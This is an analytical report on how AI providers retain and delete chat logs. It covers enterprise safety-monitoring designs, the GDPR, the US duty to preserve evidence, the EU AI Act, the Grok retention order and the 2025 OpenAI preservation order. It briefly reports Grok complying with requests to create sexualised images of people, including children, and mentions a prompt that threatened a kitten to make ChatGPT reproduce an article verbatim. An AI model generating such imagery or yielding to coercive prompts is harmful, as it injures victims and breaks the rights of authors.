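Customers have good reasons to keep conversations away from a provider's staff. The conversations may include privileged legal material, financial information that is not yet public or drug safety reports, and strict rules limit who may see such information. Many customers already have employees trained and cleared to review it. A hospital that let a provider's reviewer read a patient's details could breach its own duties, even if the reviewer was trying to prevent harm.

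Strict retention rules can also keep these organisations from using the best models. *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, cites the Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, who expects designs like PSP to make it easier for banks and healthcare organisations to use such models. These designs can also leave investigators with more evidence than ordinary ZDR does, because somebody keeps the text.

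The drawback is that the provider depends on the customer's competence and honesty. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told the same publication that ZDR moves the burden of an investigation without removing it, and that PSP is not a forensic record for businesses. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a customer that receives the alerts must also find staff to deal with them. A small clinic may leave an alert unread until Monday, whereas a large bank probably has a security team working at night.

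Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data. Customers who can choose how long to keep conversations after the monitoring window therefore have a financial reason to delete them sooner.

Some customers may themselves be responsible for the harm. Suppose the hospital group's system prompt had told the model to give short answers without warnings, and this had made the wrong doses more common. The conversations could show that the group was partly to blame, but the group would control access to them. It might refuse to share them, or share only those that supported its case. Whether a court could make it hand them over is a separate legal question.

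A malicious customer is a harder problem, because a company that used a model to plan cyberattacks would receive the alerts about its own behaviour. With PSP, OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity and could suspend the account. The published descriptions of EFS say that flags go directly to the customer, but do not explain what Anthropic can do if the customer ignores them. Anthropic can limit this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible, but that would not help if an eligible organisation had a dishonest administrator who could open the alerts and delete the stored conversations.

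Customers must also trust the provider's software. Their own records can show when the software opened a file, but perhaps not what it did with the contents or what it sent out. Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor OpenAI's preview of PSP cites an independent audit. OpenAI's white paper may help customers understand the design, but they would still need someone to check that the running system matches it.

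The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) did such a check on a related Google system, Private AI Compute, which processes data from phone apps on Google's servers. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on work that included reviewing the system's overall architecture and encrypted connections, and published a summary. They did not examine the phone apps or the underlying confidential computing platform, which are important parts of the system. Auditors of EFS or PSP would need to establish what the software can read and what it can send to the provider, and would have to repeat some of the work when the software changed.

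## When does the law require records to be kept, and when deleted?

EU privacy law requires companies to delete conversations once they no longer need them. US law requires a company to stop deleting relevant records as soon as it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither rule generally requires a company to store conversations it would not otherwise store.

| Rule | When it applies | Effect on prompts and outputs |
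|---|---|---|
| GDPR: storage limitation | Always, for personal data | Delete or anonymise them once the purpose has ended |
| GDPR: right to erasure | When a person with valid grounds asks | Delete them, unless an exception such as legal claims applies |
| US duty to preserve | Once a party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit | Keep relevant records that exist |
| EU AI Act: logs | High-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Keep logs for at least six months, though perhaps not the text |
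| US Justice Department memorandum | When prosecutors assess a company | No duty, but the company may have to justify having no record |
| EU Digital Services Act: retention order | When the European Commission issues one to a very large platform | Keep whatever the order covers |

### Deletion under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a chat linked to an account. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep such data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. The article sets no fixed period, so each organisation has to choose one and be able to defend it.

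Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, for example if the company no longer needs the data or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The exceptions include data that the company needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim, and data that EU or EU member state law obliges it to keep. A US court order does not create such a legal obligation, which mattered when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in the New York Times case.

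Suppose a patient in the methotrexate example used the provider's own chat app and makes a valid request on 5 April to have her chats erased. The doctor's report doesn't arrive until 10 April, so the provider knows of no claim and should delete them. If she asks on 12 April instead, the provider can probably keep her chats about methotrexate, because it may need them in a lawsuit. It would have to explain the refusal within a month, and it would still have to delete her chats about holidays.

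Under Article 18, a person who needs data for a legal claim can also require a company to keep the data, even if the company no longer needs them. A patient who suspects that a chatbot harmed her should therefore make this request before the retention period ends.

If she used the pharmacy chain's assistant, she would normally have to ask the chain, because the GDPR places these duties mainly on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The provider usually processes the text on the chain's instructions.

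### Is a possible investigation a good enough reason to keep content?

European regulators have rejected the broadest form of the argument for keeping every conversation in case one later matters. In 2009 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU privacy regulators, advised that companies could not store personal data at random and without limit because someone might one day sue them in the United States. The advice predates the GDPR, but EU law already limited how long companies could keep personal data.

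A company doesn't have to wait until something has gone wrong before it keeps logs. In *TK v Asociaţia de Proprietari* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered security cameras in the shared areas of a Romanian block of flats. It held that the owners' interest in safety had to be real and present rather than hypothetical, but that past break-ins were not always necessary to prove it. An AI company could make a similar case for logging all its traffic and keeping the logs for a short time, since people do misuse models and new versions do have faults. That case gets harder to make the longer the company keeps them.

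The purpose for keeping data can also end. After a server fault in 2018, the Hungarian internet company Digi copied customer data into a test database to find and correct errors. It then forgot to delete the copy, and an ethical hacker got into it almost 18 months later. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a company may not keep such a database for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that copied conversations to investigate a fault and still had them long after the investigation closed.

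Chats about methotrexate are harder to justify keeping because they contain health data, which the GDPR gives extra protection. Besides having a legitimate interest in safety, a company must meet a condition in Article 9, such as having the person's explicit consent or needing the data to defend a legal claim. A poisoned patient's complaint supports the legal-claim condition much more strongly than the possibility of a complaint does.

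The possibility of a future investigation can therefore justify keeping a limited log for a defined purpose, but not an open-ended archive. The GDPR does not restrict truly anonymous figures, so a provider could keep daily request counts for each model version indefinitely. Investigators could then still find out how many requests an affected version had handled after the text of those requests was deleted.

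### When the US duty to preserve begins

In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be well before anyone files a lawsuit. The best-known example is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a discrimination case against a bank. The judge ruled that the duty began four months before the employee made an official complaint, because almost everyone who worked with her already expected her to sue. The judge added that a company does not usually have this duty just because one or two employees think a lawsuit is possible.

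From that point the company has to put a legal hold on relevant records. In the methotrexate case, the provider's duty would probably have begun by 10 April, when the doctor reported a poisoned patient and named the assistant. A few vague complaints in March about bad medical answers might not have been enough to trigger it.

If a party loses electronic records anyway, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) limits what the court can do about it. The court can act under this rule only if all of these conditions hold:

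- The party already had a duty to preserve the records.
- It lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps.
- Nobody can restore them or replace them through further discovery.

Suppose the provider left its 30-day deletion running until 25 April. On 10 April, when its duty to keep the text began, its log went back to 11 March. By 25 April the log went back only to 26 March, so the provider would have lost 15 days of text that it should have kept. The court could not penalise it under Rule 37(e) for losing the text from 2 to 10 March, which had expired before the duty began. The rule would also not apply to any answers from 11 to 25 March if the pharmacy chain had its own copy of them.

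If the loss of the 15 days has damaged the patient's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the patient's lawyers tell the jury about the deletion. The court may impose the most serious penalties only if it finds that the provider intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. It may then presume that the missing text was unfavourable to the provider, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against the provider.

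Before 2015, some courts allowed a jury to conclude that a record lost through mere negligence would have hurt the case of the party that lost it. The committee that rewrote the rule considered this illogical, because a record lost through carelessness could just as easily have helped that party. The conclusion makes more sense when someone destroys a record to keep it out of court, since they probably expected it to hurt their case.

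Automatic deletion can still be evidence of intent. In an antitrust case about Google's app store, the company's internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless employees chose to save them. Google left that choice to each employee even after its duty to preserve evidence had begun. In 2023 the judge found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to subvert discovery. The jury was allowed to infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google's case.

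Some US organisations also have to keep certain records even when nobody expects a lawsuit. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that a prompt or an answer may become a federal record if, for example, an agency relies on it for a decision, though using an AI platform does not in itself create one. The agency can then dispose of the record only under an approved schedule, which may still allow early destruction. A government hospital might therefore have to keep an answer that a doctor acted on, but not one that the doctor ignored.

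### Has a company lost something that it never stored?

Rule 37(e) probably does not apply when a provider has no logs for a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer. The rule concerns information that a party has lost, and the provider never had a stored copy to lose. Similarly, the duty to preserve covers existing evidence and does not generally require anyone to create more.

The opposing argument is that the text did exist briefly in the provider's computers. A federal court in California accepted a version of this argument in *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007). Film studios had sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a site that helped people find pirated films and had its server logging switched off. The court held that details of users' requests counted as stored information even though they existed only in temporary memory. It ordered the operators to start preserving those details but refused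 to punish them for not keeping earlier data, partly because nobody had specifically asked for that data.

The case is almost 20 years old and concerned small records of requests rather than long conversations, so another court might not extend it to ZDR. A court that did would most likely issue an order to start recording, which would capture only future requests.

The timing of a switch to ZDR also matters. A hospital group that chose ZDR years earlier to protect patients has an innocent explanation for having no records. If it instead asked the provider for ZDR a week after the first poisoning, a court could more easily conclude that it was trying to prevent evidence from accumulating.

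### Does a provider control logs in a customer's storage?

A company's duties to preserve documents and hand them over in discovery apply to those in its "possession, custody, or control", which can include records on somebody else's computers. US courts disagree about what control means. Some, including the federal appeals court that covers California, require the company to have a legal right to obtain the documents on demand. Others, including federal trial courts in New York, may find that the practical ability to obtain them is enough.

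This could matter for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP), where the customer stores the text and the provider's software scans it. Under the legal-right test, control would depend mainly on the contract. A provider that may scan the text for misuse but may not copy it would have a strong argument that it does not control the text. Under the practical-ability test, the patient's lawyers could argue that the software already scans every conversation. The provider could answer that its staff cannot see what the software scans, that the customer holds the keys, and that the customer can withdraw access. On those facts the provider seems to have the better argument, although the published descriptions of EFS and PSP do not settle the point.

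The hospital group controls its own storage, so it must stop deletion there if it expects patients to sue it. If patients are likely to sue only the provider, the group generally has no duty to preserve evidence for that lawsuit until it receives a subpoena (a formal demand for evidence). By then, its copies may have been deleted.

A provider that can't preserve the text may still need to warn the other side about it. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a driver blamed a crash injury on a faulty airbag, but the car belonged to someone else, who had it repaired before General Motors could inspect it. The appeals court held that a party who does not control evidence should still tell its opponent where the evidence is or that it may soon disappear. An AI provider in the same position could tell the patient's lawyers which customer has the conversations and when they will expire.

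### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logs even when nobody expects a dispute, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and certain medical products. A general chat app is not normally high-risk, even though people ask it about medicine. A hospital tool sold for choosing drug doses might be, if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

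The maker of an AI system, which the Act calls the "provider", is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. That could be the firm that built the hospital tool rather than the company that runs the underlying model. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the maker to keep those logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of an organisation that uses the system, such as the hospital group. The duty covers only the logs under each one's control, which it must keep for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

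These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules without changing the wording of the three articles. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. National authorities gained their enforcement powers under the Act on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report (2026), but they cannot enforce the logging duties until those duties apply.

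Some systems may never have to comply. According to Orrick, a listed system already on the market before December 2027 will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments also let the European Commission limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for AI in regulated products where product law gives equivalent protection, so a maker of medical software could end up following a different logging rule.

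It is also unclear whether the logs must contain prompts and outputs. Article 12 requires logging that can capture events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system works, but for most systems it does not list the data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the input that led to a match. One could infer that lawmakers chose not to require content in the logs of other systems.

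But a log without text could not show that the hospital tool had recommended a daily dose of methotrexate. If the log's purpose is to identify risks, a chatbot's log arguably needs either the text or a reliable record of what the answer recommended. Technical standards could settle this, but they are late, which is one reason the European Union gives for the postponement.

Data protection law also takes precedence over the six-month minimum, and the amended Act expressly leaves the GDPR in force. Once the duty to keep logs applies, a hospital will be able to cite it as a legal obligation when a patient asks for a log to be erased. Until then, the hospital needs another reason to refuse, because the GDPR's erasure rules already apply.

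### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the maker of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The maker normally has 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, but only 10 days if someone died and two days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. The maker can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

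The maker must also investigate, but until it tells the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This works as a limited preservation rule for the system itself, but Article 73 sets no separate retention period for conversations. A company that withdraws a faulty version would be wise to keep an exact copy of it and its settings.

Because of the postponement, it is less clear when these reports will start than when the logs will. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, and neither Orrick nor Data Protection Report gives a separate date for it. But it applies only to high-risk systems, whose obligations generally start in December 2027 or August 2028, so investigators may not find such reports for earlier incidents. For AI in medical devices, reports of harm to health will mostly go through the existing medical device rules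 instead.

The amendments also change who receives some reports. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will receive them when the same company, or companies in the same group, make both the AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on. It will also receive reports about AI built into very large online platforms. That should make it easier to connect reports from several countries about the same fault.

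Article 55 separately requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. This requirement has applied since August 2025 but sets no minimum period for keeping users' conversations.

### The US Justice Department's questions about ZDR

On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on companies' use of AI. According to the Department of Justice (2026), prosecutors will use it to evaluate compliance programmes, a company's internal systems for preventing and detecting crime. The memorandum covers companies that develop, deploy or use AI, so it could apply to both a model provider and its customers.

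In a memorandum, the DOJ tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and what people did, including instructions, decisions and warnings (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice prosecutors should examine. They should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.

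Its sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began. A company using ZDR could answer both well. If the hospital group stored every prompt and output itself, the provider's lack of a copy would matter little. But if the pharmacy chain had chosen ZDR and its own logs also left out the text, nobody could show what its assistant had told patients.

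Under Rule 37(e), the chain could reply that it had lost no records, but the memorandum lets prosecutors ask why it had arranged not to have any.

However, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memorandum as saying that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. A company does not break the law by choosing ZDR, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not in itself make the company criminally liable. Prosecutors can also give credit for a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct. Companies still have an incentive to keep records because prosecutors have discretion over whether to bring charges.

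A company that deletes records to comply with the GDPR could still face awkward questions in the United States. Robinson suggests watching how retention choices made for privacy laws are treated, and the department may revise the guidance. For now, a company's best protection is probably a written explanation from the time it chose ZDR, saying why it did so and what it kept instead.

### The European Commission's order about Grok

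The European Commission used a more direct method with X, Elon Musk's social media platform, ordering it to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok, its built-in AI chatbot, until the end of 2026. The Commission announced the order on 8 January 2026, after users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

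The Commission issued the order under the Digital Services Act, as CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* notes. This EU law regulates online platforms and lets the Commission order the largest ones to retain documents it needs to check their compliance. The Commission does not have to open a formal investigation first, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026) described this order as preventive. The order extended one from 2025 about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

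Acting early was valuable because people had made many of the images in the previous few weeks. With a 30-day retention window, an order on 8 January would have saved records from 9 December onwards. If the Commission had waited until it opened a formal investigation on 26 January, the order would have saved records only from 27 December.

"All data relating to Grok" could include users' prompts and the images Grok produced. But the Commission's spokesperson described the order as telling X to keep its internal documents, which suggests emails, risk assessments and engineering records. It is unclear from the public statements whether X had to stop deleting users' private conversations with Grok. Internal documents could show what X knew about the risk, but investigators would need the prompts and outputs, or a reliable count made from them, to establish how often Grok had complied.

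The European Commission is formally investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions a risk assessment that X should have sent before introducing features with a critical effect on its risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and the lack of an assessment may itself be evidence on this point.

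X also faces an inquiry from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which enforces the GDPR. *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026), a notice from Malta's privacy regulator, the IDPC, says the inquiry concerns the apparent creation and publication of sexualised images of people in Europe, including children. X therefore has to keep evidence for one regulator while another examines how it handled the personal data in the same images. The GDPR's exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims allow X to keep what these cases require, but not to leave the images on public view.

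On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the Commission's investigation as undecided. Unless the Commission extends it, the retention order will expire on 31 December, possibly before the case is over.

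## What did the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI do?

From 13 May to 26 September 2025, a US court order required OpenAI to keep text from consumer ChatGPT and its standard API that it would normally have deleted. The order could not restore anything already deleted. News publishers later obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but these came from the chats OpenAI normally keeps, not the deleted ones the order was meant to save.

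The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023. It alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on Times articles and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. Other publishers brought similar cases, and court papers call the group the News Plaintiffs. The best evidence of reproduction is the record of what ChatGPT wrote to its users, and OpenAI was deleting part of that record.

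### From a refusal in January to an order in May

OpenAI explained its deletion rules to the Times in February 2024 and said it could not feasibly keep every chat indefinitely. In a filing of 3 June 2025, OpenAI (2025) complained that the Times did not object for ten months. But the Times had already written in January 2024 to remind OpenAI of its duty to preserve the models' outputs.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge managing discovery in the case, refused. At a conference on 22 January she asked whether OpenAI could instead set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them. She wanted to know "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

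The publishers raised the matter again in May, in a letter suggesting that OpenAI had deleted a significant volume of conversations. In the *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May, the judge noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would set the deleted data aside voluntarily. She directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI later protested that she had ruled the day after the publishers filed their letter, before it could reply.

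OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider. She refused in the *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 16 May, but invited both sides to suggest limits on the duty to preserve chats, or a way to find out whether deleted chats differed from kept ones. At a hearing on 27 May, she approved a sampling test and left the preservation order in force while OpenAI ran the test.

OpenAI then took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, who could overturn the order only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. He heard the argument on 26 June and rejected the objection the same day. His written ruling, quoted in MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025), refers only to the reasons he gave aloud in court.

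### What the order covered

According to OpenAI, the court made clear at the May hearing that the order to preserve "all output log data" applied only to the API and the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI told its users in June 2025 that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities) or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

| Content | Did the order require OpenAI to keep more? | Reason |
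|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chats that users left in their history | No | OpenAI already kept them |
| ChatGPT chats that users deleted | Yes | They might have contained evidence of copying |
| Temporary chats | Yes | OpenAI would have deleted them within 30 days |
| Standard API text | Yes | OpenAI would have deleted it after 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | OpenAI said that it did not control the enterprise logs |
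| API text under ZDR | No | OpenAI had no stored copy to keep |

The order left out Enterprise logs. OpenAI said it did not have "possession, custody, or control" of them, presumably because the customer's administrator decides how long to keep them. The same reasoning probably explains why Edu was excluded too. OpenAI's position is open to argument, because it runs the service and some New York courts ask only whether a company could obtain the records in practice.

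The exclusion of ZDR follows more directly from the order's wording. The order covered logs that OpenAI "would otherwise" delete, and ZDR normally leaves no log to delete.

OpenAI said it was saving text prompts and outputs. That would cover a patient's typed question about methotrexate, but perhaps not a photograph of the pill packet.

### How the duty ended

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty as of 26 September. The two sides had agreed to this, and Wang approved the deal on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan attribute this exception to privacy compliance in *New York Federal Court's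 OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

If a user in Ohio and a user in France each deleted a chat in July 2025, OpenAI had to keep both chats until the autumn. It could then delete the French user's chat but still had to keep the Ohio user's.

OpenAI also agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 website domains, wherever the users were located. The publishers chose the domains, most of which look like small news sites. OpenAI had made a similar offer in May, proposing to preserve the chats of particular accounts if the publishers could produce evidence against those accounts.

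### Did users delete the chats that mattered?

At the January conference, Wang had said her main worry was that ChatGPT users who had found a way around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete everything. If many did, the surviving chats would make copying look rarer than it was. The counting example has the same problem, since the users who received harmful answers might be the most likely to delete them.

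OpenAI answered that the publishers had no evidence that ordinary users obtained articles from ChatGPT, or that users who did were more likely to delete their chats. It said a lawyer for the Times had conceded that the newspaper's own examples did not reflect how the average person used ChatGPT. In an example from another publisher, the prompt threatened to kill a kitten unless the model completed an article word for word. OpenAI added that it already had tens of billions of conversations, enough for a representative sample.

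That last point is weaker than it sounds, because even a large pool of remaining chats may not resemble the deleted ones. The publishers had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, so users could have deleted half of the relevant chats without noticeably shrinking the pool.

OpenAI had a stronger case for excluding the API. API customers could not select individual logs for deletion, so nobody could hide evidence that way. The better argument for including the API would have been that the standard rule deleted all API logs after 30 days, which left almost nothing to sample. OpenAI's response was that these logs had no conceivable relevance, since software developers had no reason to use the API to read the news.

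Stein accepted the theory about ChatGPT users as a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That low standard justified keeping the chats while somebody checked, but Stein did not find that users had deleted evidence. The publishers would have struggled to offer more proof at that stage, because only OpenAI had the logs and the relevant ones were disappearing.

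### How to test the theory

The obvious test is to search random samples of deleted and kept chats for the publishers' articles and compare the rates. In a brief of 23 May, OpenAI (2025) offered a slightly different test, with one sample of chats that it ordinarily keeps and another that mixed such chats with ones it would normally have deleted.

The mixture makes a difference harder to see. Suppose that 10% of all chats are deleted, and that deleted chats contain copied articles twice as often as kept ones, at 0.012% against 0.006%. In samples of one million, the expected numbers are:

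- kept chats: 60
- kept and deleted chats mixed: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 120 = 66
- deleted chats alone: 120

Chance could easily produce a gap between 60 and 66, so OpenAI's test might have found no difference even if the publishers were right. A gap between 60 and 120 would be very hard to explain by chance. With 20 million chats in each sample, the mixed comparison would be 1,200 against 1,320, which is probably a large enough gap to detect. OpenAI could also have solved the problem by labelling the deleted chats in the mixed sample.

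The timing of deletions would also have been useful evidence. Wang imagined a user who deletes chats after hearing about the lawsuit. If users behaved this way, deletions by people who had received article text should have risen after December 2023. By May 2025, nobody could check this properly because most of the deleted chats from that period no longer existed. The order was also widely reported, which may have led people worried about their privacy to change what they deleted.

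OpenAI ran a version of the test by searching its "30-day tables", where logs stay searchable before OpenAI deletes or compresses them. The result appears in a later court filing by the publishers but is redacted in the public copy, so outsiders still can't tell whether selective deletion happened.

### The 20 million conversations

While the order was in force, OpenAI and the publishers also negotiated over the chats that OpenAI had kept all along. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but eventually agreed to start with 20 million. In August 2025 they chose nearly all of those 20 million from a list of metadata.

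They needed a sample because the way OpenAI stores old chats makes them hard to search. In a filing of 10 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old chats and moves them to offline storage, where only a little metadata, such as the date, remains searchable. To find every chat that mentions "The New York Times", it would have to decompress billions of them. An investigator looking for "methotrexate" would have the same problem, because the text would exist but searching all of it might not be practical.

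OpenAI decompressed the chosen conversations and ran software over them to remove identifying details. In October, OpenAI and the publishers disagreed about what it should hand over. OpenAI wanted to search the sample for the publishers' names and for matching runs of words, and to produce only the conversations that search found. The publishers estimated that this would have been between 200 and 1,200 conversations. OpenAI suggested that they could rely on metadata and classifier labels for the rest.

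In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats in the sample. She considered even the chats without news articles relevant, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on what else people do with ChatGPT. An incident investigator would also want the whole sample, because working out how often a problem occurs requires counting the chats without it too, and a search finds only the answers that match its terms.

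OpenAI warned that its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers but left in other private details, such as a user's finances or immigration status. In a letter to the court, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy argument a pretext. Wang refused to reconsider in early December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. The National Law Review lists the three safeguards he relied on: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had removed personal identifiers, and a protective order already restricted how evidence in the case could be used. He also noted that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones had been tapped.

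The publishers still could not do much with the data. The version OpenAI delivered on 15 December contained more than 19 billion redactions, an average of over 1,200 for each of the 15.4 million logs the judge counted. Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about five months after the publishers had sent their list and a week before the deadline for gathering facts. Even that version hid some of the publishers' names and web addresses, which made it harder to search.

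Heavy redaction could be just as damaging in a medical investigation, because software that removes too many names and numbers might delete the drug's name and the dose.

### Did OpenAI obey the order?

In February 2026 Wang said there was still an issue about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". The publishers moved for sanctions on 9 July, alleging that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order, including more than a million of the conversations they had chosen for the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI replaced these, and another 731,402 that it said were lost to a processing error, with other conversations. The two figures add up to at least 1.7 million, but elsewhere the motion puts the total at more than two million, or 10% of the sample.

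The replaced conversations are a good test of whether the order worked. If a user deleted a 2023 chat in August 2025, the order should have saved it so that OpenAI could supply it. If the user deleted it in October, after the general duty to preserve chats ended, OpenAI could have lost it without violating the order. The publishers say the deletions happened while the order was in force, but the public version of their motion does not give the dates.

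Replacing lost chats with others can also bias a sample. The publishers say this one now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Those conversations are the most likely to draw on a news article published the same week.

Some of their other complaints need more caution. They say OpenAI "compressed tens of billions" of chats and so made them unsearchable. Compression is an obstacle, but it is reversible, and OpenAI reversed it for the 20 million chats. The loss of "virtually all" the API logs is more serious because it is permanent, although most of it would have happened under the 30-day rule before the order existed.

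The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search its logs. In May 2025 OpenAI said it had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for particular content. The publishers say that an OpenAI witness admitted in April 2026 that it did have one, and that since June 2023 it had held 78 million conversations with the personal details removed. OpenAI had assembled these conversations for an internal project on whether its models repeated copyrighted text. Much of the testimony is blacked out, so it is hard to judge how far the mechanism could have searched the main archive.

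Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang had already ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million further logs. These appear to be the 78 million and a second set of 10 million. In May, OpenAI said that the publishers had been able to inspect the larger set since April 2025. It seems that neither side's lawyers had recognised it, or that OpenAI's had and did not say so. These old chats survived because researchers had copied them, so no legal hold was needed to save them. An incident investigator should ask a provider about its research datasets as well as its logs.

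OpenAI rejects the accusations. In its reply of 13 August, it called the motion an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*). Reports of the case up to early November mention no decision on the motion. By then both sides were also waiting for a ruling on whether the main copyright claims could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

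Among other penalties, the publishers want the court to find that the logs contained, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. If the court agrees, the finding will settle the point for the lawsuit. But a penalty for lost evidence reflects how a company behaved, so nobody should later cite the finding as an estimate of how often ChatGPT reproduced articles.

### Would the saved logs help to investigate an incident?

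Records saved under the order could help investigate a fault that happened at the right time. If OpenAI had been the provider in the methotrexate example and the fault had run from 2 March to 13 April 2025, the order would have saved API logs from at most the last day of the fault, because on 13 May those logs would have gone back only 30 days, to 13 April. The order might also have saved some ChatGPT conversations from March that users had deleted since the middle of April.

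If the same fault had begun on 1 June 2025, the order would have preserved all six weeks of text from the standard API and consumer ChatGPT. In the counting example, where 40% of traffic came from ZDR customers, a hold in force from the first day would have raised the observable share from 40% to 60% for anyone allowed to read the logs. If the fault had begun in October 2025, the order would have preserved no additional text, except from the accounts linked to the listed domains.

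The 20 million conversations are a poor substitute. They are at most about one in a thousand of the tens of billions that OpenAI kept. If they were a random sample, a fault that produced wrong answers in 14,400 conversations would appear in only about 14 of them. That might be enough to show the fault existed, but it would give only a very rough estimate of the fault's size. OpenAI has also removed the names, so the publishers' experts could not warn the patients. The protective order would probably also prevent them from sending a dangerous answer to a health regulator without the court's permission.

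### Could OpenAI's own safety staff use them?

The preserved data probably could not be used for a general search, although no published ruling in the case decides this. The order required OpenAI to keep the data and store it separately. It neither allowed nor expressly forbade any other use, and the October deal did not address the question.

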